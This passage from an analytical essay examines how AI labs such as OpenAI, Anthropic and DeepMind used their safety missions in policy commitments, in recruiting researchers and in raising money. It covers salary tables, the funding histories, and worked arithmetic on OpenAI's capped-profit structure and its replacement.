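Copying can also weaken a standard. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its framework that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had warned in Perrigo's article that the companies had set up "a process that could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". He wanted governments to set the thresholds.

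Anthropic has used its influence over such rules both to support regulation and to make it less demanding. In 2024 it opposed the first version of a Californian safety bill, SB 1047, and asked legislators to remove powers to penalise companies before any harm had occurred. After amendments, it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but the governor vetoed it. A year later Anthropic endorsed a lighter Californian law, which requires the largest developers to disclose how they guard against catastrophes.

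### The promise to pause

The most demanding commitment in Anthropic's 2023 policy was to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. The company first loosened some smaller promises. For example, it had promised to define its fourth safety level before it had a model that needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without publicly defining the fourth, and a spokesperson said a 2024 revision had replaced the earlier promise.

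In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause even if others did not. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It kept a narrower promise to delay if it was ahead of its rivals and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the company's October filing for its stock market listing in the same way. He took it to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does.

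The change is defensible because in the middle range of Katja Grace's game, a developer should hold back only if its rival does. A conditional promise suits that situation better than an unconditional one. But the competitive pressure Anthropic described in 2026 is almost the same as the pressure Vernor Vinge described in 1993, and the race to the top was supposed to counter it. If competition keeps a careful lab from stopping alone, the lab needs an agreement with its rivals or a law.

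### What the company told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states that the company's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. The founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

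The structure protects the founders from outside shareholders better than it protects the public from the founders. The duty to balance leaves the company a lot of discretion. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) says the filing gives the company "wiggle room". Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust.

Anthropic's S-1 filing warns investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger, but he was struck more by the business plan. He reads the plan as depending on AI that improves AI, with Anthropic saying it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The founders of the first labs had feared that same process, which I. J. Good called an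 intelligence explosion.

### Did the founders speed up what they feared?

Some critics in the safety movement fault the argument for Anthropic because, they say, its founders had done more than almost anyone to start the race they wanted to make safe, even before founding the company. Four of the seven founders, Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, co-wrote the scaling-laws paper, and Brown was first author of the GPT-3 paper. Publishing both papers showed competitors that larger models would work and how to build them. Amodei and Brown had also worked with Christiano on learning from human feedback, which later helped OpenAI turn a raw language model into a popular product.

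Hao's reporting supports part of this. Because of GPT-3, DeepMind put more resources into language models, and researchers at Google and Facebook asked their managers for more resources too. The critics add that Anthropic then became another well-funded competitor. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company, now worth about $1 trillion, as losing allies who helped make it.

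The founders would first argue that others would have done the same work without them. Google researchers had invented the Transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, in 2017. Alec Radford had built the first GPT at OpenAI, and Sutskever was eager to make it larger. Someone would surely have tried this within a few years. However, Google's leaders had the invention, the money and the chips, and they still declined to make one giant model their priority after GPT-3 appeared. Amodei had to argue for GPT-3's size against sceptical colleagues. If he hadn't, OpenAI might have taken smaller steps, and it would have had less to publish in 2020. This defence is therefore more convincing about the general direction of the research than about its speed.

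Christiano has offered another defence, based on what researchers call a hardware overhang. Chips get cheaper whether or not anyone uses them for large models. If everyone had waited, the first company to scale up could have made a much bigger and more sudden jump, leaving people less time to notice problems. Christiano thinks this effect was real, and he guesses that it outweighs all the extra safety work that the movement would have done if AI had progressed more slowly.

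That would mean the early scaling did some good, but the argument assumes that chip production doesn't respond much to demand. In fact, once large models had proved useful, companies ordered far more chips and Nvidia designed better ones for them, so the early scaling helped pay for new hardware even as it used up the existing overhang.

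## How did the labs use their mission to recruit researchers?

When OpenAI's founders began hiring in late 2015, most of the researchers they wanted already worked for Google, Facebook or DeepMind, or had offers from them. The founders could not match the pay, so they argued that their cause was better. Their emails show how they made that argument and how soon they had to offer more money as well.

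### The launch announcement

On 22 November 2015 Greg Brockman sent Elon Musk an early draft of OpenAI's announcement. He most wanted it to appeal to the researchers OpenAI hoped to hire. He wanted to enter the field as a neutral group and turn the conversation towards "humanity winning", and he thought this was also the best way to build a leading research institution. He had both a moral and a practical reason for the message, and the email doesn't show which mattered more to him.

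Musk suggested writing one version of OpenAI's announcement for the public and a longer one for recruits. He also wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. On 8 December he told Sam Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent" and that he wasn't sure Brockman understood that.

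Musk's draft opening made low pay part of the appeal. He admitted that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer" but said the goal and the structure were right, and hoped this was what mattered most "to the best in the field". This implied that a researcher who chose Google's higher pay might not be one of the best. OpenAI kept the flattery in the version it published three days later, but replaced the remark about pay with "the work is difficult".

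The founders had also tried to make the pay fit the mission. In June Altman had proposed giving researchers shares in Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator he ran, so that their gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build". Researchers who don't profit from a particular AI system have less reason to rush its release. Musk thought that combining a salary from one organisation with stock from another confused the incentives. Altman also planned to require board approval before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and to mention this rule in researchers' employment contracts, according to an email that OpenAI later published.

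### What the first recruits gave up

On the morning of the launch, 11 December, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" and was cornering people at NIPS, the field's main conference. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He thought the mission motivated them all but that the increase would be "a good signal". An hour later he reported that the recruits felt great and were saying "bring on the deepmind offers", because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side.

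Altman's report is weak evidence about the recruits' motives. He was writing to the lab's main backer, who had just asked whether Ilya Sutskever had given a solid yes, and he didn't say which recruits he was quoting. The remark was also harsh toward DeepMind's founders, who had obtained safety promises from Google but disclosed so little about them that a researcher choosing between the two labs could hardly give the founders credit for them.

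The next day OpenAI raised its founding researchers' salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each of them to promise to ignore all counteroffers. New recruits got $175,000 and a target bonus of $125,000. In February 2016 Brockman sent Musk these figures, along with what he knew about what rivals paid.

| Researcher | Rival's yearly pay | OpenAI's yearly offer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
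| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million from Facebook, a spoken offer | $275,000 | −$975,000 |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 at Facebook | $300,000 with the target bonus | −$500,000 |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 at Google, mostly stock | $275,000 | −$490,000 |
| John Schulman | $250,000 from DeepMind | $275,000 | +$25,000 |

On these figures, Tulloch would have given up 62% of his pay and Goodfellow 64%. The founding researchers, and Goodfellow if he joined, would also get 0.25% of Y Combinator's stock. By Brockman's valuation, that stock was worth about $260,000, which would have cut Goodfellow's first-year loss to about $230,000.

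Brockman wrote to Musk that Tulloch was close to accepting OpenAI's offer but worried about the pay cut, and asked whether to hold firm. "Let's go higher," Musk replied, writing that DeepMind would otherwise beat them. For about ten weeks, OpenAI had relied on its mission to make up for low pay.

Tulloch stayed at Facebook for years. Goodfellow joined OpenAI in March, and its tax filing for 2016 suggests that pay was one reason. Siviq, a website that publishes data on nonprofits, lists his salary as $208,243, which is about nine months' pay at $275,000 a year. He also got a $600,000 bonus, the same amount Brockman had said Goodfellow's Google stock was worth each year. OpenAI therefore paid him more for about nine months than Google had been paying him for a full year. He went back to Google about a year after joining.

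Sutskever earned $1.9 million in 2016, including a $1 million bonus. Schulman earned $275,000 and Brockman $175,000, while Musk and Altman took nothing. OpenAI spent $7.1 million on pay and benefits for a staff of 52, three times its bill for cloud computing. Sutskever and Goodfellow together received well over a third of the $7.1 million.

The public learned of these figures from Metz's *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* (2018). According to Teslarati, Sutskever answered that he had turned down offers for "multiple times the dollar amount" he accepted, and that others had done the same. If so, he gave up at least $1.9 million a year. The mission seems to have persuaded some researchers to accept lower pay, though how much they gave up varied widely. Zaremba and Sutskever gave up a lot, Schulman gave up nothing once OpenAI had raised his pay, and the mission was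 not enough to persuade Tulloch to accept the pay cut.

### The moral high ground

Two years later, pay was still a problem for OpenAI. "We lose people on comp currently, but pretty much only on comp," Brockman told Musk in January 2018, in the email where he called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool. He badly needed that tool because he wanted OpenAI to grow from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020.

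To keep the moral high ground, he thought OpenAI should also give governments unbiased advice and "be perceived as" a place that did good for the research community. He wanted its safety work to be more than the "fig leaf" that Musk had complained of at other institutions. Four months earlier, in September 2017, Musk had also said that in changing OpenAI's structure they must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground", according to notes of a call that OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out*.

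Researchers are hard to replace, so they can press a lab to live up to the reputation that attracted them if they leave when it doesn't. But most of them can't see the board's deliberations or the contracts with investors, so a lab can abandon the policy behind its reputation for a while before the reputation suffers. OpenAI stopped being purely a nonprofit just over a year after Brockman's email, and its new capped-profit company could offer employees equity, which addressed the weakness he had described.

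### From the Singularity Summit to career advice

Shane Legg and early investors had come to DeepMind through the people around the Singularity Summit, but most of its first researchers came through universities. Daan Wierstra and Alex Graves, for example, had done their doctorates at the Swiss institute where Legg did his. Around 2010 a researcher who wanted to work on human-level AI had almost nowhere else to go, so DeepMind could attract such people without claiming to be more ethical than anyone else. Some of them were later hard to hire away. In February 2016 Brockman named Graves as one of the two scientists OpenAI most wanted and did not have, and called him "a DeepMind loyalist".

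OpenAI, and later Anthropic, drew on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the most effective ways of doing good. The movement's main source of career advice is 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit named after the number of hours in a typical career. In 2017 it interviewed Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, for the episode *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. In the episode description, 80,000 Hours told its audience of idealistic job-seekers that OpenAI's researchers were among the most elite in machine learning and "have $1b at their disposal". Musk had chosen that figure so that the lab would not sound hopeless, and the researchers did not have that much money. OpenAI (2024) later disclosed that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else.

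Other 80,000 Hours episodes were closer to practical guides. Jan Leike, a safety researcher at DeepMind, described DeepMind's application process and what it was like to have "some of the world's greatest minds as coworkers". A 2018 episode featured Daniel Ziegler, who had joined OpenAI by an unusually quick route, and Catherine Olsson, who had also worked there and wrote a step-by-step guide for others to follow.

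Ziegler became first author of OpenAI's 2019 paper on training language models with human feedback, a safety method that later helped make these models popular. People who followed the advice because they wanted to make AI safer could easily end up speeding up its development.

Much of this network ended up at Anthropic. Olsson joined early, Leike joined in 2024, and Holden Karnofsky, who had run the movement's largest AI funder, joined in 2025.

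### How the advice changed

The first version of 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as seeming reasonably inclined towards safety. As late as February 2024, an 80,000 Hours staff member argued that even a lab job unrelated to safety could be the best step for some readers.

That spring several safety researchers resigned from OpenAI, and it came out that the company had used financial pressure to make departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it. 80,000 Hours narrowed the OpenAI listings on its job board to roles in security and direct safety work. Some critics wanted it to go further, arguing that any listing looks like an endorsement and that anyone who would only hear of OpenAI through a job board is unlikely to improve its safety.

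When 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) introduced a revised guide in August, they wrote that the past year's events had made them more concerned. Their answer on whether to work at a frontier lab was now "it's complicated". They still thought some safety, policy and security jobs there were among the most valuable anywhere, partly because the labs have stronger models and more compute than outsiders. But they thought most other lab jobs mainly speed up the arrival of dangerous systems, and they suggested avoiding work that has this as a primary effect.

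80,000 Hours also warned that colleagues can gradually change a person's mind about the risks for social reasons, and that high pay makes it hard to leave. It rejected the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway. A lab usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so if the work is harmful, that person will probably do more harm than the runner-up. If the lab is also short of talent, as high salaries suggest, each person who accepts a job adds to the work that gets done.

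The movement still supplies the labs with recruits. Its *Opportunities Board* has listed a job at OpenAI investigating "AI Self-Improvement Risk", labelled as having direct high impact. The first question on 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* is whether the visitor works at a frontier AI company or expects to soon. The organisation now treats lab employees as an influential group, much like politicians, whom it lists next.

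### Who leaves and who stays

In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was drawing engineers away from its rivals, based on data from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports results from a second dataset, compiled by the British firm Zeki Data, which covers 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies.

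| Company | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals for each departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22, in 2025 |
| DeepMind | 78% | About 2, in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7, in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3, in 2025 |

In the spring of 2023, about 12 people joined DeepMind for each one who left. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize with Demis Hassabis, went to Anthropic in June 2026.

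The labs' sizes and growth explain a good deal of these numbers, which makes them weaker evidence that engineers prefer the lab that talks most about safety. Suppose one lab has 2,000 engineers and another has 250, and 2% of each move to the other in a year. The smaller lab would gain forty engineers and lose five, a ratio of eight to one, even though engineers at both labs were equally likely to switch. SignalFire itself expected some imbalance between a fashionable start-up and DeepMind's larger, longer-serving team.

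Growth inflates the second column. If a lab's staff grows by a fraction g in a year while a fraction d leaves, then

arrivals per departure = (g + d)/d = 1 + g/d

Zeki puts yearly growth in these jobs since 2022 at 27% for DeepMind, 97% for OpenAI and 152% for Anthropic. If DeepMind and Anthropic each lost 10% of their staff every year, DeepMind would have 3.7 arrivals per departure and Anthropic 16.2. Given the growth rates, the published ratios imply that roughly 7% of Anthropic's staff and 21% of OpenAI's leave each year. SignalFire's two-year figures imply yearly rates of about 11% and 18%. By both sources' figures, Anthropic keeps people better than OpenAI does, but the difference is smaller than the published ratios suggest.

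Anthropic's lead over DeepMind in SignalFire's data is only two points, which could be due to chance. Fortune described the 80% retention rate as covering people hired "over the last two years", but SignalFire counted people who had joined at least two years before. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, they joined between 2021 and early 2023, and Anthropic was tiny for most of that time. If the group had 150 people, chance could move the figure by about six points either way. These people had also chosen an obscure company with an unusual purpose, so their retention rate may be a poor guide to retention among the thousands who joined later.

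Both datasets rely on public information, and SignalFire's comes from what people put on their LinkedIn profiles. Three months after praising Anthropic, SignalFire picked Meta as the best of the big companies. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) explains that the start-ups' retention was hard to assess because they had small staffs and short histories.

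Neither firm recorded why anyone moved. An engineer who joined Anthropic in 2022 could have stayed out of belief in its mission, or only for the money, because the shares were multiplying in value and employees who leave early usually lose some of them.

### How much did the mission do?

The mission probably mattered most when a lab had little else to offer. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI had 600 graphics processors for 55 people, or about eleven each, and he estimated that DeepMind gave each researcher 50. Researchers who turned down Google or Facebook in those years accepted less computing power and, in many cases, less money. They also got distinguished colleagues and the freedom to publish, and Sutskever privately valued that freedom as a recruiting aid. Nobody can now separate the effect of those attractions from that of the mission, but they seem unlikely to fully explain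 a pay cut like Zaremba's.

The evidence suggests that later recruits were motivated more by money and success. The five current and former DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan blamed the departures on rivals' money, low morale, shares in companies about to go public, and frustration at Google's place in the AI race, but not on safety concerns. If researchers leave a lab because it is falling behind, every lab has to race partly to keep its staff, including the people it hired to make AI safe.

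Freedom to publish still matters to some researchers. Zeki's researchers link departures from DeepMind to stricter rules, including a six-month embargo on some papers, and a former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab were suddenly building products for Google. But the most popular destination was Anthropic, which doesn't publish how it trains its best models either, so the wish to publish can't be the main reason for most of the moves.

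Money alone doesn't keep researchers at a lab. Thinking Machines, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 and was losing researchers to OpenAI six months later, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic kept growing even though Amodei refused to match Meta's largest offers. Yet Meta hired almost as many of the people who left DeepMind as Anthropic did, without claiming to be the careful lab.

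OpenAI's board tested what employees meant by the mission when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. Over 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. They objected that the board had told managers that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". They may have thought Altman served the mission better than the board did, but they also stood to lose a share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion, and many were loyal to their colleagues.

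Researchers who change jobs because of the mission tend to move between labs that make the same promise. Leike left DeepMind for OpenAI, then resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. OpenAI broke up the safety team he had led. Anthropic became somewhat more careful and OpenAI somewhat less, which lowers the overall risk only if Anthropic's research or the example it sets for other labs outweighs what OpenAI lost.

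## How did the labs use their mission to raise money?

The labs raised their first money with the same mission that persuaded some researchers to take a pay cut. Their backers had three main motives. Some feared AI and wanted a say in how people built it. Some wanted an unusually large return and would bet against expert opinion to get it. Others, mostly big technology companies, wanted access to the technology.

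Each lab's mix of funders changed in a similar way. People who feared AI, or at least took AGI seriously, paid for the early years. Once compute cost more than they could or would give, the labs turned to companies with other aims and changed their own ownership or control to accommodate them.

### DeepMind's first backers

Shane Legg recalled that he and Demis Hassabis needed an investor contrarian enough to ignore professors, who would all advise against funding an AGI company. Peter Thiel was an obvious candidate because he already gave money to the Singularity Institute. Legg and Hassabis arranged to speak at the 2010 Singularity Summit, which got them into a party at Thiel's house.

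Hassabis knew that Thiel played chess, so he talked about chess instead of DeepMind. He suggested that the game works so well because a bishop and a knight are worth about the same but move completely differently. Thiel invited the founders back the next day, and later invested £1.4 million of the roughly £2 million in DeepMind's initial funding.

Thiel later refused to invest more, which is normal for someone who makes many long-shot bets. DeepMind had no products and had to look for other backers. Elon Musk, who met Hassabis in 2012, invested about $5 million. He said in 2014 that he wanted to keep an eye on AI and wasn't looking for a return. His stake kept him informed but didn't give him the power to stop Google from buying the company.

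### Jaan Tallinn's plan

Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune from the internet phone service Skype, had the clearest theory of why someone who feared AI should fund it. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) reports that he doubted the danger until March 2009, when he spent four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky in a restaurant at San Francisco airport.

*Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) is an edited transcript of a call between Karnofsky and Tallinn, which Dario Amodei also joined. Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits". He said the world needed many more safety-conscious research groups, "be they commercial or not", and that he knew of only two to five. He expected important discoveries to come from neuroscientists and AGI start-ups. DeepMind fitted that description, as a start-up run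 by a neuroscientist.

Holden Karnofsky suggested that a safety group should sell useful products while it worked on safety, because profits and prestige would help it and customers would test its ideas. Tallinn disagreed, comparing this to requiring that a cure for a fatal disease also have some other use. Amodei was more broadly sceptical. He said that if there was a bomb, the actions people associated with defusing it might be the most likely to set it off. Ten years later, Amodei founded a company that did roughly what Karnofsky had recommended, and Tallinn led its first funding round.

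Tallinn put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he told Semafor. His fund invested in DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, a stake that would have been worth about $6 million when Google bought it.

Tallinn's theory works best for labs that could raise all the money they want from other investors. Suppose a lab wants exactly $100 million and has offers of $150 million. If a worried investor supplies $20 million, the lab takes $20 million less from others and its budget stays the same. But if the other offers come to only $80 million, the worried investor's money increases the lab's budget by a quarter. Labs with plenty of other offers also have the least need to listen to him. DeepMind in its early years was probably closer to the lab with too few offers.

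Jaan Tallinn had mixed feelings about Anthropic from the start. He led its $124 million funding round in 2021 and was glad that a safety-focused lab would exist, but he also thought "this is proliferation", since another competitor might make all the labs move faster. He didn't take a board seat and instead argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, who he felt shared his worries.

By April 2023 Tallinn thought his strategy had failed. An institute he had co-founded had published an open letter asking for a six-month pause, and Anthropic and other labs he had funded had not signed it. He still considered Anthropic the most careful lab he had seen, but he wasn't sure that anyone should be doing such dangerous work, and he wanted governments to limit the compute used in training. Investors have the most influence before they hand over their money, but nothing Tallinn told Semafor suggests that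 he had made his investments conditional on a lab's willingness to pause.

### The billion-dollar pledge

OpenAI first raised money from donors. Musk persuaded Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, and promised, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

The nonprofit raised $137 million in cash, according to OpenAI (2024). It also got computing credits and discounts worth $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft and Google. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Musk's lawsuit, puts his share at about $38 million. He paid $12.7 million of that as office rent and gave most of the rest in quarterly gifts of $5 million.

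Musk therefore supplied about 28% of the cash. Other donors gave about $99 million, so covering the rest of the $1 billion would have cost him roughly $900 million. He paid about 4% of that, though he had set no deadline and OpenAI never spent close to $1 billion as a nonprofit. According to OpenAI, he suspended his quarterly gifts in 2017, during the quarrel over who would control the company, and Reid Hoffman stepped in to cover salaries and running costs. Musk kept paying rent until September 2020.

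Journalists kept repeating the larger figure. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, wrote that backers had "endowed" the lab with $1 billion. Such a large pledge reassures recruits and other rich donors, but it can also discourage donations, because a lab with a billion dollars does not seem to need more money.

### A $30 million board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the largest grant-maker in effective altruism, recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by offering general funding and proposing a partnership. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board.

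Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership more than on what the money would buy. It gives these reasons:

- Labs at the front of AI research would be essential to safety work, because they employ the best researchers and can make the subject respectable.
- If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have much more influence over the outcome than groups that only worked on reducing risk.
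- A close relationship would help Open Philanthropy respond to events it could not predict.

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its advisers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties may have helped the partnership, but they also made it harder for Open Philanthropy to judge OpenAI impartially.

The grant gave OpenAI $10 million a year, more than enough to cover its whole staff at the 2016 level, when it spent $7.1 million on pay and benefits. That sum would have been trivial only to a lab that actually had a billion dollars. But the blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, thought that the money was too little to matter to OpenAI and that the lab was really getting approval. By his count, the grant was bigger than all of Open Philanthropy's other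 AI safety grants combined. He was probably right that it gave OpenAI legitimacy among people who worried about AI.

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI raises the same problem as Tallinn's investments. OpenAI already existed and might have found other donors or gone to investors sooner. In that case, the grant gave Open Philanthropy influence without speeding up AI much. But if OpenAI couldn't easily have replaced the money, the grant helped a frontier lab go faster.

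The influence also had limits. In September 2017 Altman told Musk's go-between, Shivon Zilis, that the plan to create a for-profit company had annoyed Karnofsky. Altman thought Karnofsky might offer more money, perhaps $100 million, if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Eighteen months later, with Karnofsky on the board, OpenAI created a for-profit company anyway. He left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded Anthropic.

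### Why donations ran out

In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy compared OpenAI's finances with DeepMind's for Musk. He put DeepMind's 2016 operating costs at around $250 million, excluding compute, and guessed they had since grown to about $500 million a year. Alphabet, which made about $20 billion in profit in 2016, could easily afford this.

OpenAI's donations in 2018 fell slightly short of its expenses. In 2017, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had thought a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman saw a clear path only to tens of millions. Altman testified that OpenAI aimed for $100 million in 2018 and raised just under $50 million, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. The nonprofit reported $51 million in expenses that year, according to Fortune (2026).

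The founders also considered an initial coin offering, in which an organisation sells digital tokens to the public. One version would have let buyers pay for compute in advance. Altman told Musk in January 2018 that members of the safety team had many concerns about unintended effects. Musk refused to support the idea, saying it would cause "a massive loss of credibility", and Brockman replied that the founders had been moving towards the same view.

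Brockman also wrote in the email, which OpenAI later published, that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years. Among these possible backers, he found some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". Someone who believes that AGI is close has a good reason to want a stake in the company that builds it, which a donation doesn't provide. By staying a nonprofit, the founders therefore gave up more money as their case became more convincing.

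In his last warning, on 26 December 2018, Musk gave OpenAI a 0% chance of mattering beside Google without a dramatic change. He wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI did eventually need that much, but not as soon as he claimed. It built GPT-3 within eighteen months of his warning, after raising a little over $1 billion from investors.

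### How the capped-profit company worked

OpenAI announced its solution on 11 March 2019. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company, in which investors could make a great deal of money but only up to a fixed maximum. The rules were roughly these:

1. The nonprofit's board controlled the company.
2. Each investor negotiated a cap. For the first round it was 100 times the money invested.
3. Investors and employees received returns up to their caps, and the nonprofit owned anything beyond them.
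4. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.
5. Investors and employees signed an agreement that the OpenAI Charter came first, even if this cost them their whole stake.

Hoffman's charitable foundation and the venture firm Khosla Ventures were among the first investors, in a round of just over $100 million. OpenAI then moved all the nonprofit's employees and nearly all its intellectual property into the new company. The nonprofit's yearly expenses fell from $51 million to $3.3 million.

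To see what the cap did, suppose an investor put $10 million into the first round in return for 1% of all future profits.

| Total profits paid out | 1% share | Investor keeps | Nonprofit gets from this share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

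The cap makes no difference here until the company has paid out $100 billion. The real threshold was higher. An OpenAI representative testified that the overall cap was "north of $250 billion", and according to FindLaw, investors and employees had to receive all of that before the nonprofit received any of the rest.

OpenAI capped its investors' returns at 100 times their money, so if it had been only moderately successful, it would have treated them much like an ordinary company would. The cap was a promise about what would happen if OpenAI built something as valuable as AGI, in which case its founders expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than they would owe to investors and staff. The cap was also a good sales pitch to investors, because it implied that they could make that much.

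The limit was still generous for so risky an investment. If an investor either reaches the cap or loses everything, the investment breaks even on average when

chance of reaching the cap × cap = 1

If returns are capped at 100 times the investment, a 1% chance of reaching the cap is enough for an investor to break even on average. A year earlier, Altman had discussed a cap of 50 times with several large companies, which would have required a 2% chance.

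### What Microsoft bought

Zilis told Musk that in those talks, four or five big companies seemed willing to accept a capped return "just for access reasons". In 2016, Microsoft had offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million if OpenAI would help promote Microsoft's cloud service. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement.

In March 2018, just after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, wondered in an internal email whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had paid for an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

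In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, build it a supercomputer and become its exclusive cloud supplier. In return Microsoft got a share of the profits, capped at $20 billion, and the exclusive right to commercialise one model for a year, during which OpenAI could not release that model openly. Microsoft also gained the right to a seat on the nonprofit's board, though it had not used it at the time. Kahn noted that some of the money might come straight back to Microsoft as payment for computing.

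OpenAI partly protected its mission by limiting the commercial partnership to technology short of AGI, and Brockman said that OpenAI could refuse to license anything that went against the mission. But OpenAI needed its partner's computers to reach AGI, so it had a strong reason to keep that partner happy in the meantime.

The caps changed as Microsoft put in more. The last column of this table uses the same all-or-nothing assumption as before.

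| Year | Microsoft invested | Most it could receive | Multiple | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 | 5% |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 | 17% |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first | 6 | 17% |

The multiple fell, as OpenAI had said it expected, but the 2023 cap would grow by 20% a year from January 2025. After ten increases it would reach about $370 billion, or 37 times the original investment. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* argues that OpenAI is better described as a company that tends to negotiate caps with its investors than as a "capped-profit company", and the court's figures support this description.

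### The end of the cap

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit stakes with ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company and Microsoft holds about 27%. The Foundation still appoints the company's board and can receive more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

At the time, the Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, far more than any donor had ever given it. Whether this was a good exchange depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Suppose the old cap was exactly $250 billion, and ignore the possible extra shares. If total profits are P, in billions of dollars, the nonprofit would have received P − 250 under the old rules, or nothing if P was below 250. It now receives 0.26 × P. The two are equal when

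P − 250 = 0.26 × P, so P is about 338

| Total profits | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | $26 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.75 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with shares than under the cap if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, but much worse if OpenAI transforms the economy, which is the outcome the founders designed the cap for. The new arrangement is slightly better by comparison than this suggests, because later investors had added to the total cap and the Foundation may get extra shares.

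Altman said the old structure had made sense when "it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", as quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. By 2025 there were several, including one founded by former OpenAI staff. Investors were also pressing for the change. According to Obsolete, those in the previous two rounds could reportedly ask for $26.6 billion back if OpenAI didn't loosen the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines.

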